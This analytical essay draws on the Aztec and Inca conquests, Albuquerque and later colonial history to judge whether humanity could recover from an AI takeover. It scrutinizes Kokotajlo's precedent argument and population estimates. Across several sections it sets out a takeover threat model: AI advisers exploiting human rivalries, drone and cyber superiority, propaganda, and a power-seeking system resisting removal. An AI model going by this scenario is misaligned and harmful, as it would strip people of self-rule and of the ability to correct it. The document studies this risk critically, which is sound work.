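# The conquest of the Americas and colonial empires as evidence on whether subjugated peoples recover

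## The question and the terms it needs

The Spanish conquest of the Americas followed Christopher Columbus's landing in the Caribbean in 1492. Within about forty years, it brought down the two largest states in the hemisphere, the Aztec Empire of central Mexico and the Inca Empire of the Andes. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, Hernán Cortés left Cuba for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon. Francisco Pizarro marched into Peru with fewer. Both had local help, but they faced empires of millions. Historians have long argued over how such small forces could win, and a world history textbook from Macmillan lists the conquistadors' audacity and military superiority among the usual answers.

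Spain then ruled both regions for roughly three centuries and lost them in the 1820s. Millions of people still speak Quechua, Nahuatl and the Maya languages today. Other peoples fared worse. Some vanished, and some still live under governments that outsiders founded on their land. It is not obvious what this record implies about whether subjugation can be permanent. Subjugation here means rule by outsiders whom the ruled people did not accept and cannot remove.

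Some writers on artificial intelligence care about the answer because they expect AI systems to end up in the conquerors' position. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used the Spaniards Cortés and Pizarro and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque to argue that a small, more capable group can seize power over a much larger one. He added that a single set of case studies "doesn't prove anything about AI".

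An AI takeover here means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes this from a group of people using AI to seize power. He also describes three kinds of loss that people might suffer, versions of which colonized peoples have experienced. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to find food and shelter and to build good lives. Disenfranchisement leaves people with no influence over the course of civilization.

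The history of empires bears on whether people could ever regain control if AI systems took it. It cannot settle how likely AI systems are to take control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records wide disagreement among experts on that question.

### The argument in five premises

The reasoning from colonial history to AI runs through five claims.

1. Small, better-equipped groups have seized control of far larger populations.
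2. The harm to the conquered was vast, yet most of the large conquered peoples survived.
3. Most colonial rule has ended.
4. It ended because of conditions that historians can identify.
5. Those conditions would hold under AI rule (the optimist's version), or they would not (the pessimist's).

Premises 1 to 4 are only about human beings, and an optimist and a pessimist can accept all four. Suppose both think that European empires fell largely because the ruling states exhausted themselves in wars with one another. The optimist expects AI rulers to come into conflict too, giving people a chance to recover. The pessimist thinks AI systems might settle their differences without a ruinous war, or that a single system might have no rival. They agree about the history but disagree about premise 5, and more facts about the British Empire can resolve that disagreement only if they show which conditions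 mattered.

Popular versions of the argument tend to give this step little attention. *The coming fall of the AI empire*, an opinion piece in the Oman Observer, argues that no empire has ever lasted and that an AI empire would therefore fall too. It attributes the fall of earlier empires to arrogance, the cost of two world wars, and subjects who learned to use their rulers' laws and weapons, but it gives no reason to expect those causes to apply to machines.

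On the other side, *Why an AI takeover could be very likely*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, lists "A successful takeover is permanent" as one of its five premises. PauseAI argues for the other four under their own headings, but supports permanence with little more than the remark that an AI in control could stop other AIs from taking over. That remark doesn't address any other threat to the AI's control.

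Colonial cases are also cited directly in support of the pessimist. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a stronger newcomer "locks in a system that the less capable original agents cannot undo". Its examples include the British colonization of Australia and the Scramble for Africa, European states' partition of the continent in the late nineteenth century. Both examples support premise 1, but only Australia gives much support to the claim about lock-in, because nearly all the rule Europeans imposed in the Scramble had ended within a century.

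Another optimistic view does not depend on empires falling. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If that is possible, people could live alongside more powerful machines without being subjugated. The colonial record is less relevant to this view, because it mostly covers cases where the weaker side did lose control of what it cared about.

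### Colonies and dates

This report distinguishes throughout between settler colonies and extraction colonies. In a settler colony, newcomers take the land and come to outnumber or replace the earlier inhabitants. In an extraction colony, a few newcomers live off the labour, taxes or trade of a local majority. Australia is a clear example of a settler colony, and British India of an extraction colony, as was most of colonial Africa. Many colonies mixed the two, and Mexico and Peru began much closer to India than to Australia. A colony's metropole is the home country that rules it. Creoles are people of European descent born in the American colonies.

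Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, fell to Cortés and his allies in 1521, and Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Between 1810 and 1825 Spain lost its colonies on the American mainland, mostly to movements led by creoles. Between 1945 and 1975 the European powers gave up most of their colonies in Asia and Africa. Decolonization is the ending of a metropole's formal rule over a colony, though people usually use the word for this later wave.

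### Four measures of recovery

Recovery is the undoing of subjugation, and a people can manage it in one respect and fail in another. Four measures keep the respects apart:

- **Survival as a people:** descendants of the conquered still exist and still regard themselves as that people.
- **Population:** their numbers, compared with those before the conquest.
- **Self-rule:** the people control their own government. Independence that settlers win for themselves on the same land does not count.
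- **Cultural continuity:** language, religion, law and knowledge have passed down from before the conquest.

A hypothetical island people numbered 100,000 when a foreign fleet arrived. Disease and forced labour cut them to 8,000 within a century. Today they number 140,000, and everyone on the island recognises them as a distinct people. Only a few hundred old people speak the language, and the old religion has gone. The island is a province of a republic that settlers founded when they broke away from the colonial power, and the settlers' descendants run it. The islanders have survived as a people and fully recovered their population, but they have recovered very little of their culture and none of their self-rule. Someone who judged by census figures would call this a success, as would someone who judged by a list of former colonies. The second mistake is less excusable, because the independence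 on that list belongs to the settlers' republic.

Self-rule is the most important measure of recovery for the comparison with AI, because humanity could survive in large numbers, and might keep its culture, under AI systems it could not remove.

### What makes a loss unrecoverable

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) divides risks into endurable and terminal ones. Victims can recover from endurable risks or find ways to cope with them, while terminal risks annihilate the victims or cripple them irreversibly. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole, meaning that the outcome would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's examples of terminal loss on a smaller scale come partly from colonial history, and include the genocide of "several Indian nations" and permanent enslavement, which its victims may survive.

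In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord sorts existential catastrophes by which outcome becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form. Permanent subjugation under AI would be an unrecoverable dystopia.

The most exact treatment is recent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require two things for permanent human disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction, and no realistic means of restoring it will ever again exist. They give each its own quantity. *H*(*t*) stands for the influence people have at time *t*, on a notional scale from 0 to 1. *Q* is the probability that people escape permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous AI process *F* has begun:

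*Q* = P(no permanent loss of agency | *F*)

Neither a low *H*, which describes a bad present, nor a low *Q*, which is a judgement about the whole future, shows by itself that the loss is permanent. The same paper adds, about collapsed civilizations, that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery will never come. This applies equally to conquered peoples. Spanish rule in central Mexico ended in 1821, but in 1700, when the peoples there had lived under it for almost two centuries and their *H* was low, an observer might reasonably have judged it permanent.

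"Unrecoverable" will therefore mean that no realistic path back remains, however long one waits. This defines the term by prospects, which people can misjudge. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, leaves open whether to define existential catastrophes by prospects or by what actually happens. Defining "unrecoverable" by prospects also makes the historical evidence lopsided. A people's recovery refutes the claim that its loss was permanent, but five hundred years without self-rule cannot confirm that claim. Only the people's complete disappearance confirms that the loss is permanent.

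Official definitions of losing control over AI are less strict on this point. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes situations in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition, treats the distinction between costly and impossible as critical, and notes that the impossible cases need not end in extinction. Most decolonization belongs in the "extremely costly" category.

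*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) plots twelve published scenarios on two axes, the severity of the harm and the difficulty of stopping it. This distinction is also useful for colonial history, since some brutal regimes were brief and some milder ones lasted. The paper reserves its top category for outcomes that are both maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction, and excludes human disempowerment as too uncertain. Its chart therefore omits the case that most resembles colonial rule, in which humanity survives under lasting control.

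### The point of no return

A people can lose its chance to resist long before it suffers the worst of a conquest. Kokotajlo made a similar point about AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He argued that the date that matters is when people who want to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it, which could be years before any machine visibly holds power. In one of his examples, weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI development.

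He has reasoned the same way about the conquistadors. The point of no return is the time after which the conquered no longer have a realistic chance to expel the conqueror. For his purposes, the conquest was complete at that point, even if the worst harm took a century to arrive.

A commenter on the 2020 post objected that no such moment exists on its own. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball depends on how strong a net you have. Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that he had tied the idea to a particular group with a particular amount of influence.

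Anyone who dates the point of no return has to state who was resisting and with what. By the late summer of 1521, the people of Tenochtitlan could no longer have driven the Spaniards out. An alliance that also included the Mexican states then fighting beside Cortés, which nobody formed, might have been able to do so for some time longer.

*AI timelines and points of no return* discusses a "soft" point of no return, when people could still switch the systems off but lack the political will. This term has a similar problem, because, as one reader replied, political will comes and goes, so "no return" is an odd description.

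A loss can still be recovered after the point of no return. The peoples of central Mexico passed that point in the sixteenth century, but Spanish rule still ended, because a ruler can weaken for reasons that have little to do with the ruled. Much of premise 4 concerns those reasons.

### Why a conqueror is the nearest human case

A plague or an asteroid strike can kill more people than any army, but an army can stay and defend what it has won. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, uses this contrast to argue that an AI takeover would be permanent. Survivors of a pandemic or even a nuclear war would probably be free to rebuild, whereas a takeover would leave an adversary in place that kept shaping the world to suit its own goals. Joseph Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking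 AI system would also actively work against the people trying to remove it.

Mexico suffered a natural disaster and a conquest at once. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlan during the war, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*. Unlike a virus, the Spanish government had interests in what the survivors did and could respond when they resisted. After Túpac Amaru II led a great rising in the Andes in 1780, officials executed him and then banned Inca dress and plays about the Inca past, because they thought such things kept alive the hope of another Inca king. This capacity to respond makes conquest a better comparison for an AI takeover than natural disaster, despite the many differences between a colonial government and an AI.

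The contrast shows why recovery would be harder, not that it would be impossible. AISafety.info goes too far in calling permanent control an "inherent feature" of an AI takeover. Spain's kings also meant to keep their empire for good, but lost it. Bostrom classes even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable for humanity, however many people it destroyed, because humanity could eventually recover. Recovery depends on whether the ruler can resist it indefinitely.

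If a misaligned superintelligence can prevent people from ever recovering, they get no second attempt. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes this risk from problems such as climate change because there may be "only one shot at getting this right".

Colonial rulers needed the people they ruled, a weakness that an AI ruler might not have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a related limit on ideologies. An ideology that harmed people too much would leave too few of them to sustain it, but this limit would loosen if AI systems could sustain the ideology instead.

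## How small forces overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires

The Spaniards depended on local people well before they ruled them. Cortés found allies within months of landing in Mexico, and by the end of the war they made up almost all of his army. Premise 1 is that small, better-equipped groups seized control of far larger populations, so it matters how much of the conquest those groups carried out themselves.

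### Cortés in Mexico

Cortés had no authority to make conquests. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, chose him in 1518 to lead a voyage along the Mexican coast and then changed his mind, but Cortés sailed anyway. Kokotajlo puts the force that landed in April 1519 at about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, slightly below Macmillan's figures.

Some of Cortés's men were friends of Velázquez and planned to steal a ship and warn him. In *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, Cortés told the emperor that he punished the plotters and then, on the pretext that his ships were unseaworthy, ran them aground so that nobody else could leave. On 16 August he set out from the coastal town of Cempoala with 15 horsemen and 300 infantry. Another 150 men stayed behind to finish a fort at Vera Cruz.

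Cempoala had only recently come under the rule of the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma. By Cortés's account, its people complained that Moctezuma took their sons for sacrifice, and they asked for protection. When subjects of Moctezuma offered to lead Cortés around Tlaxcala, an independent state at war with the Aztecs, the Cempoalans warned him that this was a trick to keep him from a useful ally. He took their advice. The Tlaxcalans at first attacked him, and joined him only after hard fighting. Cortés was writing to justify an illegal expedition, so his numbers are suspect, including the 50,000 warriors he credits to Cempoala's province, but he had little reason to invent advisers who understood the country better than he did.

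Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people, in November 1519. The Spaniards stayed for 235 days, and historians disagree about who was in charge. In the traditional version, which Kokotajlo follows, he took Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. The historian Matthew Restall thinks Moctezuma went on governing, that the Spaniards lived under escort as his guests, and that they seized him only when war was close.

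Álvaro Enrigue, who reviewed Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* for The New York Review of Books in 2018, finds much of this convincing. No writing by any of the captains survives from those 235 days, which is strange for rebels who expected to defend themselves in court. But Enrigue objects that Restall ignores testimony from several soldiers, some of them hostile to Cortés, that Moctezuma accepted some kind of allegiance to the Spanish king.

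In the spring of 1520 Velázquez sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with a force at least twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés left some of his men in Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, the men he had left behind massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned and was besieged with them. Moctezuma died during the siege, and chroniclers disagree on whether Spaniards stabbed him or his own people stoned him. On the night of 30 June the Spaniards fought their way out and, according to the American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*, lost two thirds of their men.

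The expedition could easily have ended there. The survivors reached Tlaxcala, where their lives depended on their hosts, while the new Aztec ruler, Cuitlahuac, tried to rally the other Mexican states against them. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, recounts how the Tlaxcalan lord Maxixcatzin argued for standing by Cortés and persuaded his people. In 1520, Tlaxcala therefore rejected a proposal for the alliance most likely to have expelled the Spaniards.

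When the siege of Tenochtitlan began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon and 13 brigantines his men had built for the lake. Estimates run from 80,000 to 200,000 warriors for his local allies and from 80,000 to 300,000 for the defenders. In *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*, Cortés counted only 200 Spanish infantry in his own camp on the causeway, 25 of them archers or musketeers, and a little over 250 men on the boats. He also reported that some of his allies had joined the defenders.

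Some of Tenochtitlan's subjects went over to Cortés. Fitch (2004), in *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies*, reproduces a passage from Cortés's third letter in which the lakeside city of Xochimilco and some Otomí villages offer him their service and apologize for being late. On 13 August, Tlaxcalan warriors caught the last Aztec emperor, Cuauhtémoc, as he tried to escape.

### Pizarro in Peru

Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. A few years earlier, an epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread overland ahead of the Spaniards, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir. Two of his other sons then fought a civil war over the succession, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won. Atahualpa let Pizarro come to him at Cajamarca because Pizarro promised gifts and useful information and said he came in peace.

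At the meeting, Pizarro's men opened fire on Atahualpa's retinue and took him alive. The Inca troops nearby drew back. Kokotajlo suggests the strange weapons frightened them and that they feared for the emperor's life. For several months the Spaniards gave orders through their prisoner. Then they killed him, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.

The Spanish went on governing through puppet emperors, chiefly Manco Inca, until he escaped in 1536 and raised a revolt. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. His following dwindled and he withdrew to the mountains, where the last Inca stronghold, Vilcabamba, held out until 1572. Meanwhile the conquistadors fought a civil war.

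The figure of 168 is accurate for Cajamarca but misleading for the conquest as a whole, which took forty years. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent histories, including R. Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse*. Covey stresses the Andean and Afro-Peruvian soldiers who fought for the various Spanish factions, and another of the books describes thousands of Cañari warriors marching north with the conquistador Sebastián de Belalcázar. Covey also describes Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. So the Spaniards held on even though the novelty of their weapons was wearing off. The evidence is poor, however, because few people who saw the last days of Inca rule left any record, and Spaniards who took no part in the conquest wrote most of the printed accounts.

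### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque had no epidemic or civil war to help him. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade and shut everyone else out. By 1513 he had largely carried out the plan, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo judges that the Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and cannon, and says local allies were crucial here too. Albuquerque also had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

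Portugal gained very little land this way. It held Goa, Malacca, Hormuz and other harbours, while the rulers of the interior kept their territory, their armies and most of their taxes. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo showed a map of the much larger area Portugal later held in India, but acknowledged that gaining it took many more years.

When Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that Albuquerque took trading ports and did not conquer civilizations, Kokotajlo replied that this made no difference, because Albuquerque had beaten forces much larger than his own and Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than he had. That is a fair answer about who wins battles but a poor one for premise 1, which is about control of populations. Albuquerque's thousand men had good ships, a modest edge in weapons and no epidemic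 to help them, and they took only some harbours.

### What Kokotajlo argued

Kokotajlo offered the conquistadors as counterexamples to a simple picture of AI takeover. In that picture, an AI system that starts out in a laboratory with hardly any resources can win only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, which would take nearly godlike technology. The conquistadors fought mostly with swords, and their guns took about two minutes to reload. Many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. They came close to annihilation several times.

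Technology therefore could not be the whole explanation. In the original essay, Kokotajlo asked what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubted that they would have taken over Mexico. He also did not think the three commanders were simply geniuses, because it would be odd for one small region to produce three in a generation. He guessed that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill gained from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, the Spaniards had practised on the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The people they attacked had never dealt with anything similar.

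He drew four lessons, each of them about a handicap that did not prevent a small force from conquering a large region quickly.

1. The conquerors had a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Since diplomacy did much of the work, he suggested picturing a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.
2. Their technology and cunning were better, but not by much. An AI system might manage with superior software for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence and propaganda, and no new physical technology at all.
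3. They knew very little about the places they invaded. An AI system that learned quickly could also begin in ignorance.
4. They were at odds with one another. AI systems might likewise take over while competing fiercely among themselves.

In the talk he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The newcomer offers people something better to rally around than its rivals do, and beats those rivals one at a time, gaining allies for the next fight with each victory.

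The thought experiment about the 500 warriors does not separate the effect of the Spaniards' experience from that of their other advantages. The warriors would have lacked that experience, but also ships bringing more men and the standing of outsiders who claimed to speak for a great king across the sea. Kokotajlo himself says that this claim may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their audiences. An AI system could easily have some of these advantages without the others.

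### The predictions he scored

Kokotajlo had based the essay on Wikipedia articles. Before reading any proper histories, he published a list of what he expected to find in them, with probabilities for most items, and later graded his own predictions. The predictions most relevant to the argument are below.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes, though the book gave no figures |
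| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| Disease helped the Spaniards keep control afterwards | 60% | Somewhere between ambiguous and no |
| Cortés had much more relevant information than the Aztec leaders | 90% | Probably true, but less so than expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics worse than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
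| The Aztecs had a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Disease mattered in Peru mainly by reducing troop numbers and starting the civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro planned his strategy around Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes, he even interviewed Cortés |
| The Incas knew little or nothing about the fall of the Aztecs | 90% | Yes, they knew nothing |

After reading three long history books, he decided that his original claims had been right. The list supports some of them better than others. It supports him well on Peru, where Pizarro knew what had worked in Mexico and Atahualpa had never heard of it. Diplomatic cunning was half of his explanation, but the list marks it as "unclear" for Mexico. The Aztecs also had excellent intelligence about Cortés from the moment he arrived. Reading more history could not properly settle whether Cortés would have succeeded in Mexico without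 smallpox.

Another problem is that Kokotajlo scored himself against a source likely to overstate how much a few hundred Europeans achieved by themselves. He used William Prescott's histories of Mexico and Peru, a 1,400-page classic published in the 1840s. Dyck describes the tradition that Prescott founded as one in which brave and resourceful Europeans are the main actors and Indigenous people have secondary roles.

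### Disease

Barnett thought that Kokotajlo had missed the main cause. He argued that epidemics from the Old World had wrecked both empires before the Spaniards conquered them. He pointed to Africa, where Europeans conquered little before the late nineteenth century, although many societies there had technology no better than the Incas'. Those societies shared the Europeans' immunities.

Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque, and that in Mexico it had killed people on both sides, since nearly everyone on both sides was Mexican. He added that even if disease had killed 90% of the population, the Spaniards would still have been hopelessly outnumbered. They would have taken a region 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000 times, and that would still need explaining.

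Barnett answered that a society that loses nine tenths of its people hardly exists. Its chain of command is gone, the survivors are sick or nursing the sick, and nobody understands what is happening. He could imagine an Inca fleet taking Madrid if 90% of Spaniards had just died. In a reader's summary, which Barnett accepted as fair, Kokotajlo treats a 90% loss of population as a loss of roughly 90% of a society's power, while Barnett treats it as a loss of something like 99.9%. On Barnett's figure, the invaders' disadvantage of 10,000 to 1 shrinks to 10 to 1, which a small edge in weapons and tactics could plausibly overcome.

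The 90% fall in Mexico's population took place over the whole century after the conquest, so the figure overstates the losses by 1521. McCaa reexamined the Spanish and Nahuatl sources on the smallpox epidemic of 1520 because another historian, Francis Brooks, had called it a mild outbreak of the kind familiar in Europe. McCaa found that Brooks had misread his sources, and concluded that the epidemic was far deadlier than smallpox in Spain but killed fewer than half the population. One conquistador, Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, testified that more than a quarter of the people died and that this hastened the end of the fighting.

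Barnett is more convincing on leadership. Most adults in Spain had already had smallpox as children, but in Mexico it struck adults and children at once. It killed Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of the capital and was assembling a coalition against them. New Aztec rulers normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them, and McCaa notes that Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do so. Cortés took those towns one by one, often by negotiation. When he returned to Texcoco in January 1521, he met no resistance, partly because many warriors there were still too weak to fight.

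The disease also killed leaders allied with Cortés, including Maxixcatzin, but even these deaths may have strengthened his position. In his account to the emperor, Cortés said so many lords were dying that the people asked him to choose their successors. He may have exaggerated, but if this is even partly true, the deaths gave him chances to install lords who owed him their positions, whichever side their towns had been on.

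Kokotajlo's best reply was that Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and lost it only because his own men provoked a revolt. This depends on the traditional account of the 235 days. If Restall is right that the Spaniards were guests for most of that time, Cortés never ruled Mexico before the epidemic, and the reply fails. The testimony about Moctezuma's allegiance is some evidence against Restall, but a polite formula of allegiance is very different from handing over a government. Even if Restall is right, Kokotajlo is still correct that Cortés got into the capital and won Tlaxcala as an ally without any help from disease.

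In Peru the epidemic had passed by the time Pizarro arrived, but it had killed the emperor and set off the war between his sons. Kokotajlo answered that civil wars are common enough without epidemics. He added a qualification to the essay, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading the histories, but it would have been better to leave it in.

### Whose war it was

The outline of a University of Warwick lecture on the two conquests lists five explanations for Spanish success: providence, technology, disease, centralized Indigenous government, and division among the Indigenous peoples. Since the 1990s, a group of historians has put most weight on division. Their approach, the New Conquest History, grew out of research on documents in Indigenous languages. Restall is its best-known author. Dyck says that scholars following the conquistadors kept asking how a small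 group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires, a question he considers misleading. In his view, the Spaniards joined a war and were mostly not the ones who defeated those armies.

Restall calls the conflict in Mexico the Spanish-Aztec War, and treats the Spaniards as one small faction in a struggle that Tlaxcala led. In his reading, Tlaxcala had won a series of victories over the Aztecs by the autumn of 1519, with the Spaniards as a minor unit in its army. In the final campaign, the Spaniards were about one soldier in two hundred. Stefan Rinke, in another book that Dyck reviews, argues that the "conquest of Mexico" was the conquest of Tenochtitlan, the last stage of a larger Mesoamerican war. Local states joined the Spaniards because it suited their own plans, and some were better off for a while afterwards. Restall has come to dislike the phrase "native allies", because local rulers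 often took the initiative and recruited the Spaniards.

Restall also counts more Spaniards than the traditional story, in which Cortés arrived in the capital with 250 soldiers and conquered an empire. Ships kept bringing more men during the war. According to Enrigue's review in The New York Review of Books, Restall puts 980 Spaniards in Tenochtitlan on the day it fell and between 2,600 and 3,000 landing in Mexico over the whole war. About two thirds of them died. The total was small by the standards of the Aztec Empire, but five or six times the number who first came ashore.

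Kokotajlo can accept most of this, because his own model includes local allies. He estimates that they made up 98% of Cortés's army. When a critic said that Europeans had not really conquered the Americas, he replied that by the same standard Alexander did not conquer Persia. McCaa quotes a military historian who judged Cortés's victory "more political than military".

The remaining disagreement is over who was using whom. If Cortés was recruiting followers, as Kokotajlo argues, his skill explains a good deal. But the Cempoalans' advice and the debate in Tlaxcala suggest that the Tlaxcalans were using him at least as much as he was using them, and for two years this went very well for them. Kokotajlo wondered why no ambitious local ruler exploited the divisions among the Spaniards and prevailed. Tlaxcala's rulers came close. They used foreign soldiers to destroy the enemy that had surrounded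 them for decades, but they misjudged what would happen next.

### Expeditions that failed

A list of conquerors who succeeded proves little without the ones who failed. Kokotajlo anticipated this objection and denied that he had cherry-picked his cases. He said the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he predicted, from Cortés and Pizarro alone, that a third case must exist and went looking for one. The prediction came true, which is to his credit. But he was searching for successful conquerors, so he could not have learned from the search how many others had tried.

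When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo thought that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. Narváez, for example, landed in Florida in 1528 after losing to Cortés and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto landed there in 1539 with some 600 men and spent three years fighting his way across what is now the southeastern United States. He died without conquering anything, and about half of his men got out.

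De Soto's expedition counts against the view that experience made the difference. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, and he had the same kind of weapons and more than three times as many men as Pizarro. He also knew first-hand how to take a ruler hostage, and repeatedly tried it on local chiefs. But the region had no emperor whom millions obeyed and no tax system to take over, so each people he met could refuse him separately.

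Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, failed for a different reason. Dyck describes his attempt to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire in 1534–35. Many of the people he forced to go with him, most of them Indigenous captives from Guatemala and Nicaragua, froze to death in the Andes, and by the time he got across, a rival Spaniard had already founded Quito.

Kokotajlo can fairly reply that Narváez and de Soto found no empire to attack in Florida, and that Alvarado went after part of an empire whose emperor Pizarro had already killed, so Kokotajlo's count of two out of two stands. But two cases are few, and they are not independent, because Pizarro was copying Cortés. The failures also suggest that the great empires were easier to capture than their size implied, because each already had a centre from which a conqueror could rule. Many less centralized peoples held out for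 much longer.

### How the Spaniards ended up above their allies

On the day Tenochtitlan fell, the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours could have killed every Spaniard in Mexico. Enrigue points out in The New York Review of Books that the Spaniards had lost two thirds of their men and lacked the money, people and technology to govern what they had won. The real victors were Tlaxcala and Texcoco, yet Spain ended up ruling the country.

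One reason the allies did not unite against the Spaniards is that the Spaniards did not demand everything at once. Local nobles kept their rank and went on running their own cities. In 1620, Aztec nobles still governed Mexico City under a Spanish viceroy. Because the allies lost their independence gradually, they had no obvious moment to unite and resist. Cortés also kept their armies occupied by sending them against neighbouring peoples soon after the siege. In the conquest of Guatemala, the Tlaxcalans and other Nahuatl speakers far outnumbered the Spaniards.

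Tlaxcala at first benefited from its alliance with the Spanish. The Crown kept the province under its own authority instead of granting it to individual Spaniards, and let Tlaxcalan nobles govern it through their own council. The nobles sent delegations to Spain to request more privileges, including freedom from tribute. In 1585 the Tlaxcalan chronicler Diego Muñoz Camargo completed a history of the province with 156 pictures. Those of the wars in Guatemala and El Salvador were a reminder that Indigenous warriors had done the fighting. Dyck mentions that they show crowds of these warriors surrounding a single Spaniard on a horse.

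By then the reminder was less effective. Officials went on collecting tribute, and Spanish settlers acquired land in the province despite royal orders against it. Epidemics had killed a large part of the population, and McCaa notes that siding with the Spaniards did not protect the Tlaxcalans from disease. Immigrants replaced the dead across central Mexico, until the old nobility hardly mattered. Tlaxcala had received its privileges because the Crown needed its soldiers, and that need shrank once the Aztecs were defeated and Spaniards were plentiful.

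Some allies recognized the Spanish threat sooner. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala helped Alvarado defeat their K'iche' rivals, then revolted against him, and revolted again between 1533 and 1535. Both revolts failed. By then, the Kaqchikel had already helped destroy the rival power that might have joined them.

### The version of premise 1 that survives

The premise as originally worded overstates the importance of equipment. Better weapons kept the Spaniards alive long enough for local groups to want them as allies, and enabled Albuquerque to capture his harbours. But a few hundred men could control millions only through intermediaries (the local allies, nobles, soldiers and officials who fought and governed for them). Even at Cajamarca, the closest case to a victory by arms alone, Pizarro's power depended on people continuing to obey his captive, Atahualpa.

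A more defensible premise is that a small group can take control of a much larger population by redirecting forces already within it, but seldom by arms alone. The group usually also needs a steady supply of newcomers and a lot of time. This premise supports Kokotajlo's scenario of humans with AI advisers fairly well, because modern states have plenty of rivals and grievances for an ambitious newcomer to exploit. It gives much less support to scenarios in which machines defeat a united humanity without human help, since neither Cortés nor Pizarro faced a united enemy.

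## Population collapse and recovery

Almost every people that Europeans reached in the Americas suffered losses like Tlaxcala's, whichever side it took. Premise 2 is that the harm was vast but most of the large conquered peoples survived. Two of the four measures of recovery, survival as a people and population, test this directly.

### How many people there were

The most systematic estimate of the loss comes from Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*. To test whether forest growing back on abandoned farms had lowered carbon dioxide in the 1500s, they needed to estimate how many farmers had died. They collected 119 published population estimates for seven regions and calculated the total for every combination of one estimate per region. Their best estimate for 1492 is 60.5 million people, and the middle half of the totals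 lies between 44.8 and 78.2 million. By 1600 the population had fallen by 90%, to about 6 million.

That range describes how widely scholars disagree, not a margin of error, and Koch and colleagues gave every estimate the same weight regardless of quality. The figure for 1600 has a weaker basis. They found only seven regional estimates for the period after the epidemics, too few for the same method, so they used the median of published totals for the whole hemisphere. Still, scholars agree much more about the low point than about the population in 1492, so the estimated fall depends mostly on the starting figure. If 6 million people survived, the population fell by 80% from a starting figure of 30 million, or by 55% from 13.4 million.

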